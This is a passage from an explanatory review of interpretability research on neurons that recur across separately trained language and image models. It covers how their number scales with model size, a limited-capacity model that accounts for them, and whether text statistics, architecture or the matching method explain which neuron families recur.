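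Dead neurons may contribute to the shrinking share in OPT. Larger OPT models have more neurons that never activate, and these have no variance, so they can't correlate with anything. This can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison between Pythia and GPT-2 also has an exponent below 1, and neither uses ReLU.

The seed study also found a smaller share of recurring neurons in the larger GPT-2 model, but in that study the absolute number fell too. It used a different rule and only two sizes of GPT-2, so it isn't strong evidence against the power law.

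Image models with up to 5 billion parameters followed a similar law, with exponents in the same range. The image model DINOv3 was an exception, because its number of matches didn't rise consistently with size. Its training keeps some statistics of its internal representations close to their values from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suggest that this constraint changes how neurons represent features, so the number of matches may depend on a model's training as well as its size.

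### Which neurons match

Dravid and colleagues show that neurons recur across model families, but they don't report how many of these Rosetta neurons are unigram, alphabet or position neurons. They asked a language model to describe a subset, using the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly, but didn't sort the whole population into types.

Simple detectors are probably not the only neurons that recur across models. Most unigram and position neurons in GPT-2 are in the first few layers, but the Rosetta neurons in Pythia are spread across many layers. Some models, including Pythia-6.9B, have more Rosetta neurons in early layers, and no single pattern holds for all model sizes.

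The neurons in OPT-350M, unlike those in the other OPT models, don't specialize in small sets of n-grams, so the model could provide a rough test. If n-gram detectors make up a large part of the Rosetta population, matching OPT-350M with Pythia-410M should produce fewer pairs than the power law predicts. Dravid and colleagues include this match in their fit but don't discuss it separately.

The study is poorly suited to finding shared position neurons. GPT-2 and OPT both have learned position embeddings, but the team matched them only in comparisons that also included Pythia. Every comparison includes Pythia or Qwen2.5, which use rotary embeddings, and no one seems to have found neurons like OPT-125M's ten oscillatory ones in a model with rotary embeddings. Such neurons could recur in GPT-2 and OPT without appearing among the Rosetta neurons. A direct comparison between GPT-2 and OPT, with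 a separate count of neurons that pass the mutual-information test, would be more informative.

It is also not entirely clear what counts as a neuron in Qwen2.5, which has a gated MLP. Dravid and colleagues define a neuron by the formula for an ordinary MLP, with one set of input weights. They don't specify whether they recorded the gate or its product with the other input projection, and these can differ in sign and respond to different inputs.

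### More selective outputs in larger models

According to Dravid and colleagues, Rosetta neurons become more selective as models grow, while other neurons remain unselective. They call this the neuron polarization effect.

To measure selectivity in language models, researchers calculated the cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights and each token's unembedding vector, then took the excess kurtosis of these values (kurtosis minus 3, the value for a bell curve). High excess kurtosis means the neuron's output lines up strongly with a few tokens and hardly at all with the rest. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average excess kurtosis for Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons stayed near zero.

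The width of the residual stream could produce some of this rise. Suppose a neuron's output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the unembedding vectors of one token in a thousand, and the other unembedding vectors point in random directions. With 768 coordinates, 0.3 is about 8 standard deviations from zero, and the excess kurtosis is 3.8. With 5,120 coordinates, the width of Pythia-12B, random cosine similarities are smaller, so 0.3 is more than 21 standard deviations from zero and the excess kurtosis is about 98. If a neuron's output didn't line up with any token, its excess kurtosis would stay near zero at both widths. Real unembedding vectors aren't random, so the true effect is probably smaller. Comparing models of equal width but different depth would help to separate the effect of width from a change in the neurons.

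The measure also concerns a neuron's output, not what activates it. The position neurons in OPT-125M respond simply to position, but their outputs don't seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens, so they would probably have low scores. A token detector could also have a low score if later layers, rather than the unembedding, use most of its output. The rise in kurtosis is therefore little evidence about whether simple detectors become purer in larger models. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that kurtosis is only a stand-in for monosemanticity and that their results are best read as trends over whole populations.

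For image models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron and asked whether they shared one visual feature. In larger models, GPT-5.4 judged a larger share of Rosetta neurons monosemantic, but a smaller share of other neurons. It also used its description of a neuron to predict which of ten new images would activate it, and was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike the kurtosis test, this approach examines what activates a neuron, but it covers only image models and only the strongest activations.

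### A shift towards code and mathematics

In larger models, more of the passages that activate Rosetta neurons most strongly come from code and mathematics. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 strongest passages for each neuron and divided each text type's share of these passages by its share of all tokens. Code makes up 12% of the tokens and mathematics 3%.

The ratios for code and mathematics rose with model size in both Pythia and Qwen2.5. Those for general prose and conversation fell in Pythia. Random samples of other neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of text for the same number of tokens, so the larger models didn't train on more code.

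This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have proportionally fewer simple detectors. A neuron that detects only the token "function" or a closing brace would have nearly all of its strongest activations in code. Testing each Rosetta neuron with the rule for OPT's token detectors would show whether the new matches in large models detect specialized tokens or something more complex.

At least one Rosetta neuron seems to respond to a broader category. Dravid and colleagues chose a neuron in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B whose strongest passages in the Pile were JavaScript. They then used it to find JavaScript in a separate collection of functions in six programming languages, ranking each function by the neuron's average activation and keeping the highest-ranked ones up to 16 million tokens. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to a non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer that also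 seemed to respond to JavaScript. Finally, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript:

| How the functions were selected | F1 score for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| Correct labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

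Perplexity was 6.73 before the extra training. The non-Rosetta neuron selected mostly other code, especially web languages such as PHP, which may explain why training on its selection still helped more than training on a random one.

The result shows that a single neuron can identify JavaScript almost perfectly among these six languages. But the team chose one promising neuron of each kind, so the gap between 0.98 and 0.09 isn't an estimate of the usual difference. The experiment uses the neuron only to select data, so it doesn't show whether Pythia needs the neuron to predict JavaScript. Testing that would require switching the neuron off, and Dravid and colleagues don't report ablating any Rosetta neuron.

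### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law and the polarization effect with a mathematical model in which many features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank the features by importance, meaning how much each one helps to reduce the loss. The feature with rank $r$ has importance

$$w_r \propto r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

If $\beta$ is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

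Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$. To find it, take the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly and divide the variance due to that feature by the variance due to everything else, including noise. A score of 3 means that three-quarters of the neuron's variance comes from the feature. The network distributes isolation to maximize

$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

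where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so making a noisy feature cleaner helps more than purifying one that is already clean. The limit on the total grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. The value of a small increase is $w_r/(1+s_r)$, so $1+s_r$ must be proportional to $w_r$. This gives

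$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and 0 for the rest. Adding up the scores shows that the total is roughly proportional to $r_0^{\beta}$. Since the total is also proportional to $N$, the cutoff grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features whose score exceeds any fixed threshold. An exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a $\beta$ between 2 and about 1.4.

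The model also predicts how well the neurons for a feature should correlate across two networks. If the feature has the same score in both, and everything else in the two neurons is unrelated, the correlation is $s_r/(1+s_r)$. For $\beta = 2$, this is what happens when a network with a cutoff of 1,000 gets about four times as many neurons, which moves the cutoff to 2,000:

| Feature rank | Isolation, smaller network | Correlation | Isolation, larger network | Correlation |
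|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 399 | 0.998 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 900 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 3.9 | 0.80 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

With a threshold of 3, the smaller network has 500 detectable features and the larger one, with four times as many neurons, has 1,000. The ratio of detectable features to neurons therefore halves. Features that were already clean become cleaner, which is how polarization appears in the model. The remaining neurons have to represent a growing number of less important features, in mixtures that differ between networks.

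The model is a plausible account of why some neurons recur and most don't, but the evidence for it is still indirect. No one has measured $\beta$ separately, so Dravid and colleagues can fit any exponent below 1 by choosing a suitable $\beta$. They also simulated pairs of networks and recovered the predicted exponents, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons. The simulation therefore shows only that mutual matching can detect such a pattern if it exists. Researchers could test the model properly by estimating feature importance independently, for example from the increase in loss when they remove a feature.

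The token detectors in OPT fit the capacity model reasonably well, since their number generally rises with model size. The position neurons don't fit it, because in the capacity model a feature with its own neuron in a small network has an even cleaner one in a larger network, but oscillatory position neurons are common in the smaller OPT models and absent from those with 6.7 billion parameters or more. This pattern could fit only if position became less important relative to other features as OPT grew, which would contradict the capacity model's assumption that the ranking of features stays the same at every size.

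## What the families share: text statistics, architecture or the method of matching

The capacity model assumes that separately trained networks rank features in roughly the same order because they learn from similar text. Dravid and colleagues don't test this assumption, and comparing seeds can't test it either. The five copies of GPT-2 medium have the same training text, tokenizer, architecture and training settings, so any of these could explain why a neuron recurs in all five.

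If five models that differ only in their random seed all have a "however" neuron, one particular set of initial weights is unlikely to be the reason. Gurnee and colleagues varied only the seed to make counterparts as easy as possible to find, which would give a rough upper limit on how many neurons have counterparts in models that differ in more ways. That limit doesn't show which neurons each larger change would remove.

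To identify a cause, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. This is called an intervention, and one example is training two models that differ only in whether they have position embeddings. A natural comparison uses models or tokens that already differ, usually in several ways at once. Pythia and OPT, for instance, differ in training text, position encoding and activation function. The Rosetta neurons they share occur despite all these differences, but if a neuron in one model has no counterpart in the other, any of the differences could be the reason. Without either kind of evidence, even a plausible explanation is conjecture.

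### Frequent features in similar text

Training reduces the average loss, so a detector's value depends on how often its trigger occurs and how much the detector helps each time. Suppose a detector lowers the loss by 0.5 after its word. If the word makes up one token in 2,000, the average loss falls by 0.00025. For a word 100 times rarer, it falls by 0.0000025. Weight decay penalizes both detectors about equally, so the first may be worth having in every run, while the second may form only in some runs, by chance.

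Sharply defined features are also more likely to recur across models. A token either is "however" or isn't, so two models that detect it must draw the same boundary. A topic such as medicine has no clear boundary, so two models could divide it among their neurons in different ways.

There is evidence that frequent tokens lead separate training runs to similar predictions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured the KL divergence between different seeds' next-token predictions on 4,662 tokens from the Pile.

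Until about step 16 of training, the models all gave every token a nearly equal probability. Between steps 16 and 256, they converged sharply as they learned how common each token is. They diverged until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

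The loss fell throughout, so models can improve while their predictions become less similar. For example, two models that give all tokens equal probabilities have a divergence of 0. If one later gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.2, and each spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens, both predict better than before, but their divergence rises to 0.38.

Once the models used context, the seeds stayed fairly close when the next token was frequent, but when it was rare they ended further apart than they had been before training. They also agreed more on function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words tend to be frequent, but a regression that included both frequency and word type supported the main results.

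This fits the explanation from text statistics, but it is indirect evidence about neurons, because two models can make the same predictions with different neurons. Fehlauer and colleagues grouped their results by the next token, whereas a unigram neuron responds to the current token. Grouping them by the current token, which is the last one in the context, would be more relevant. The early convergence, in what researchers call the "unigram-output stage", isn't evidence of unigram neurons. A model can reproduce the frequencies of single tokens without any detectors, by making the same prediction after every token.

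Frequency alone also seems to predict the wrong rate of growth. The frequency of a word is roughly proportional to one over its rank. If features followed the same rule and were equally useful each time they occurred, $\beta$ in the capacity model would be 1, and the cutoff $r_0$ would satisfy

$$r_0\ln r_0 - r_0 + 1 = \kappa N$$

With $\kappa = 1$, going from 40,000 to 2 million neurons would raise the cutoff from about 5,300 to about 180,000. That is an exponent of 0.9, well above the 0.5 to 0.7 that Dravid's team measured. For the model to fit, rarer features would also have to help less each time they occur, or their frequencies would have to fall faster than word frequencies do.

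The effect of word frequency would be fairly simple to test. Researchers could remove most sentences containing certain common words from the training text, train models on the remaining text from several random seeds, and check whether the models still develop detectors for those words.

### Common inputs and preferred axes

The architecture could explain why simple neurons recur in early layers. Every copy of GPT-2 uses the same 50,257 tokens. The copies learn different embeddings, but each has one vector for " however" and one for position 300, and the first layers receive these vectors almost unprocessed. A neuron in each copy can align with that copy's vector for " however", and these neurons will then activate on the same tokens even if the vectors are unrelated. Deeper layers don't receive such a fixed set of vectors, so their neurons have more ways to differ. This is an inference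 from how the models work, but it fits the concentration of unigram and position neurons in GPT-2's first layers.

The activation function, another part of the architecture, gives the hidden layer a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes this as an incentive for features to line up with neurons. Voita and colleagues cite work in which researchers changed the activation function to make neurons more interpretable.

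In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested how much the axes matter in image networks. They took a small network that classified images with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to the first layer's pre-activations, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then repeated the procedure layer by layer. Accuracy fell substantially, by about as much as when the frozen layers had random weights. A layer's learned features are therefore much less useful when they no longer line up with its neurons. Without nonlinearities, the later layers could have undone each rotation.

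Even though the axes matter, different runs may put different features on them. Brown and his co-authors also paired the neurons of two separately trained networks one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total covariance. Match quality hardly changed as they made the networks wider. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. The nonlinearity may explain why some features get their own neurons, but it doesn't explain why these features are so often tokens, letters and positions.

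A shared early representation can make later neurons more alike. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Two frozen blocks were enough to significantly improve the match between the networks, in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. A similar experiment would train GPT-2 from several seeds with the same frozen embedding table. If many more neurons then recurred beyond the first layers, separately learned embeddings would be one reason so few do now.

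The seed study includes one check on the architecture, though it concerns late neurons. In GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote particular next tokens become more common after the middle layers, and neurons that suppress them predominate in the final layers. To test whether tied embeddings caused this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which have untied embeddings, and found largely the same pattern.

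### How matching and labelling favour simple neurons

Simple families may look more dominant than they are because the methods find them more easily. Correlation favours neurons with one rare, strong trigger, as the earlier calculations showed. After the matching, researchers can assign a neuron to a family only if they have a label that fits it. A program can check for a particular token, a first letter or a position, but labelling every passage about medicine or Japan is much harder.

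Gurnee's team also found more complex neurons. Some respond to negation, plurals or verb forms, which spaCy can label, and these occur throughout the network. Others respond to places in Canada, places in Japan, medical text or text in languages other than English. To label topics, the team used the names of the Pile's sub-collections and a set of hand-labelled topics. They acknowledge that this left many interpretable neurons uncategorized.

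The effects of the two steps can multiply. Suppose a model contains 1,000 token neurons and 1,000 topic neurons, all with real counterparts in the other models. If 80% of the token neurons pass the correlation threshold and 90% of those have a suitable label, 720 appear in the results. If 30% of the topic neurons pass and 20% of those have a suitable label, only 60 appear. Token neurons would then seem 12 times as common as topic neurons, although the model contains equal numbers of both.

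The choice of labels also affects what counts as a single feature. Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to cats and dogs counts as detecting one thing if the category is mammals but two if the categories are species. Similarly, a neuron that activates on "however" and "nevertheless" would score poorly with a label for either word alone but well with a label for contrast words.

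The inputs used for matching matter too. In one check, Dravid's team matched the neurons of two image models first on real images and then on generated ones. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set produced about 93% as many pairs as the real set, and about 80% of all the pairs found appeared with both sets. By those figures, about one in seven of the pairs found with real images were not found with generated ones. The GPT-2 seed study used texts 512 tokens long, so a neuron that switches on at position 700 would have stayed off throughout, and the study couldn't have matched it by its response to position.

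Selection can distort the relative size of the families, but it can't explain why the counterparts exist, because the controls that Dravid's team ran produced very few matches. The counterparts include a "however" detector that appears in five models.

### Predictions for each family

The three explanations predict different things about the four families. In the table, "text" means the statistics of the training text, and "method" means how researchers match, label and count neurons.

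| Family | Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Text | Frequent tokens have detectors in more runs | Seeds agree more when the next token is frequent | Natural comparison, of outputs only |
| Token | Architecture | Detectors depend on how early layers receive the embeddings | OPT-350M, with different normalization and narrower embeddings, lacks the usual specialization | Natural comparison |
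| Token | Method | Other families look larger under a measure that doesn't favour rare triggers | None | Conjecture |
| Letter | Text | Letter information falls if spelling has no link to meaning | Probe accuracy fell from 66.7% to 53.8% | Intervention, on embeddings only |
| Letter | Architecture | Letter information falls if the tokenizer never splits words | Probe accuracy fell from 66.7% to 61.2% | Intervention, on embeddings only |
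| Letter | Method | Letters stand out because a program can label them | None | Conjecture |
| Position | Text | Fewer position neurons form if position doesn't help to predict the training text | None | Conjecture |
| Position | Architecture | Position neurons change or disappear without position embeddings | Threshold neurons formed, but oscillatory ones didn't | Intervention |
| Position | Method | Longer test contexts reveal more position neurons in GPT-2 | None | Conjecture |
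| Dead | Text | A narrower early layer uses nearly all its neurons, because concepts are few | The first layer used only 18% of 7,455 neurons | Intervention, which contradicts the prediction |
| Dead | Architecture | The number depends on the activation function and normalization | OPT-350M uses ReLU but has no dead neurons | Natural comparison |
| Dead | Method | The number falls as the test text grows | None, since the OPT study counted dead neurons on only one amount of text | Conjecture |

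Token neurons are the most common recurring type, but they have the weakest causal evidence because no intervention in the table concerns them. The two interventions for letters come from Sato and Sasano's altered training texts and measure what a probe can recover from the embeddings, so it is unknown whether alphabet neurons would also disappear from those models.

The explanation from text statistics could also be tested easily on letters. Alphabet neurons pass the threshold for 18 of the 26 letters in GPT-2 medium. If frequency decides which letters get a neuron, most of the other eight should be letters that begin few words, such as x and z. If s or t is among the eight, frequency is unlikely to be the main reason.

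Unlike the other neurons, a dead neuron can't be matched to a particular neuron in another model, because it can't correlate with anything. The proportion of dead neurons in each layer can still recur. Comparing models of the same size trained from different seeds would show how much that proportion varies by chance.

### Causes that work together

Some of these causes can't act alone. For example, many of OPT's token detectors respond to a group of variants such as " weather", " Weather" and "weather". Such a group can exist only if the training text varies in capitalization or spacing and the tokenizer keeps the variants as separate tokens, rather than merging them as Cheng and colleagues did for their vocabulary. Because both conditions are necessary, the effect can't be divided into a percentage from each.

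The experimental evidence is clearest for position neurons. They can form without position embeddings, though the embeddings seem to affect which kind forms. The model without these embeddings still had a causal mask, so the result isn't evidence against the role of architecture as a whole. The text probably provides a reason to learn position. Near the start of a context, there is little earlier text to help predict the next token, and the best prediction may differ from the best one later on.

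The three explanations also leave out the training procedure, which the seeds share. Wild and Anderson found that the learning rate affects how many neurons stay in use, and oscillatory neurons appeared in Voita and colleagues' small model only after long training. In image models, the number of Rosetta neurons rose with size under several training objectives, such as matching images to captions and filling in hidden parts of an image, with the exception of DINOv3, which adds a constraint on internal representations. A neuron could therefore recur across seeds because the text makes it useful, the architecture makes it easy to form and the learning rate allows it to stay in use.

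Small models would be enough to separate many of these causes. Researchers could train models on two different collections of text, with two tokenizers, and with and without position embeddings. Three seeds for each of the eight combinations would require 24 training runs. They could then compare how often each family recurs between seeds of one combination and between combinations that differ in a single factor. If changing the text removed far more token detectors than changing the seed did, that would be direct evidence that text statistics are a cause. Researchers could also use these runs to test whether the effect of the text depends on the tokenizer.

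### Individual neurons or shared subspaces

Two networks can learn the same features without having the same neurons. Suppose network A has one neuron for feature $x$ and another for feature $y$, while network B has one neuron for $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and another for $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$. If the features are independent and equally variable, each neuron in A correlates at only 0.71 with its best match in B. But the two pairs are different axes for the same subspace, so each pair can be calculated from the other.

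In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues proposed three ways of matching networks to distinguish these cases. The first pairs neurons one to one, the second predicts each neuron from a few neurons in the other network, and the third matches whole groups of neurons. One-to-one pairing would miss much of the agreement in the example, which the other two methods could find. Gurnee's team cites Li and colleagues for the finding that networks share subspaces but not axes.

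Later studies of image networks seem to disagree about whether different networks share axes. Brown's team concluded that networks don't converge on a unique basis. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared networks that differed in initial weights, architecture or training images, and gradually rotated the axes to see whether the match got worse. It concluded that the axes of different networks align more closely than they would by chance.

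These results are compatible, because networks can share some axes without sharing all of them. The baselines also differ, since *Soft Matching Distance* uses rotated versions of trained networks, while Brown's team used untrained networks, which contain different information. The neurons of an untrained image network may all respond to something as simple as brightness, which would produce high correlations without any specific counterparts. This is a guess, but it would also explain why Dravid's team found so few mutual best matches in untrained networks.

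*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison of language models, supports a similar middle position. It covers 12 models from six families, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The researchers matched each unit in one model to the most strongly correlated unit in another on one set of sentences, then measured the correlation on different sentences. Between Pythia-160M and the other models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference of 0.021 was small but positive for all 12 pairs. The best rotation they found produced a closer match than the original axes, which are therefore far from optimal.

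One of the 12 pairs was two Pythia-160M models with different seeds. Their correlation was the highest of any pair, at 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Having the same text, tokenizer and architecture therefore made the two models more alike overall, but didn't make their similarity depend noticeably more on their axes. The axes seem to align because of something all these models share, such as broadly similar text or operations that treat each coordinate separately.

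Models can also be compared with human brains, which don't share their tokenizer or architecture. De Varda and colleagues matched the models' units to activity in language areas while people read the same sentences. Rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. This suggests that properties of language itself contribute to the alignment, although correlations this low leave most of the brain activity unexplained.

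The study's results don't transfer directly to MLP neurons because it examined coordinates of the models' hidden states rather than of the hidden layer inside an MLP. No activation function acts on the residual stream's coordinates one by one. The paper mentions that the residual stream may still have preferred axes because common training methods such as Adam adjust the size of each coordinate's update separately.

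An average also doesn't show how the alignment is distributed across units. A gap of 0.021 could mean that every unit matches slightly better with the original axes, or that 3% of units have a gap of 0.7 and the rest have none, which would resemble the small set of universal neurons in GPT-2. Publishing the gap for each unit would distinguish these cases. Running the token, letter and position tests on the units with the largest gaps would show whether they belong to the same simple families.
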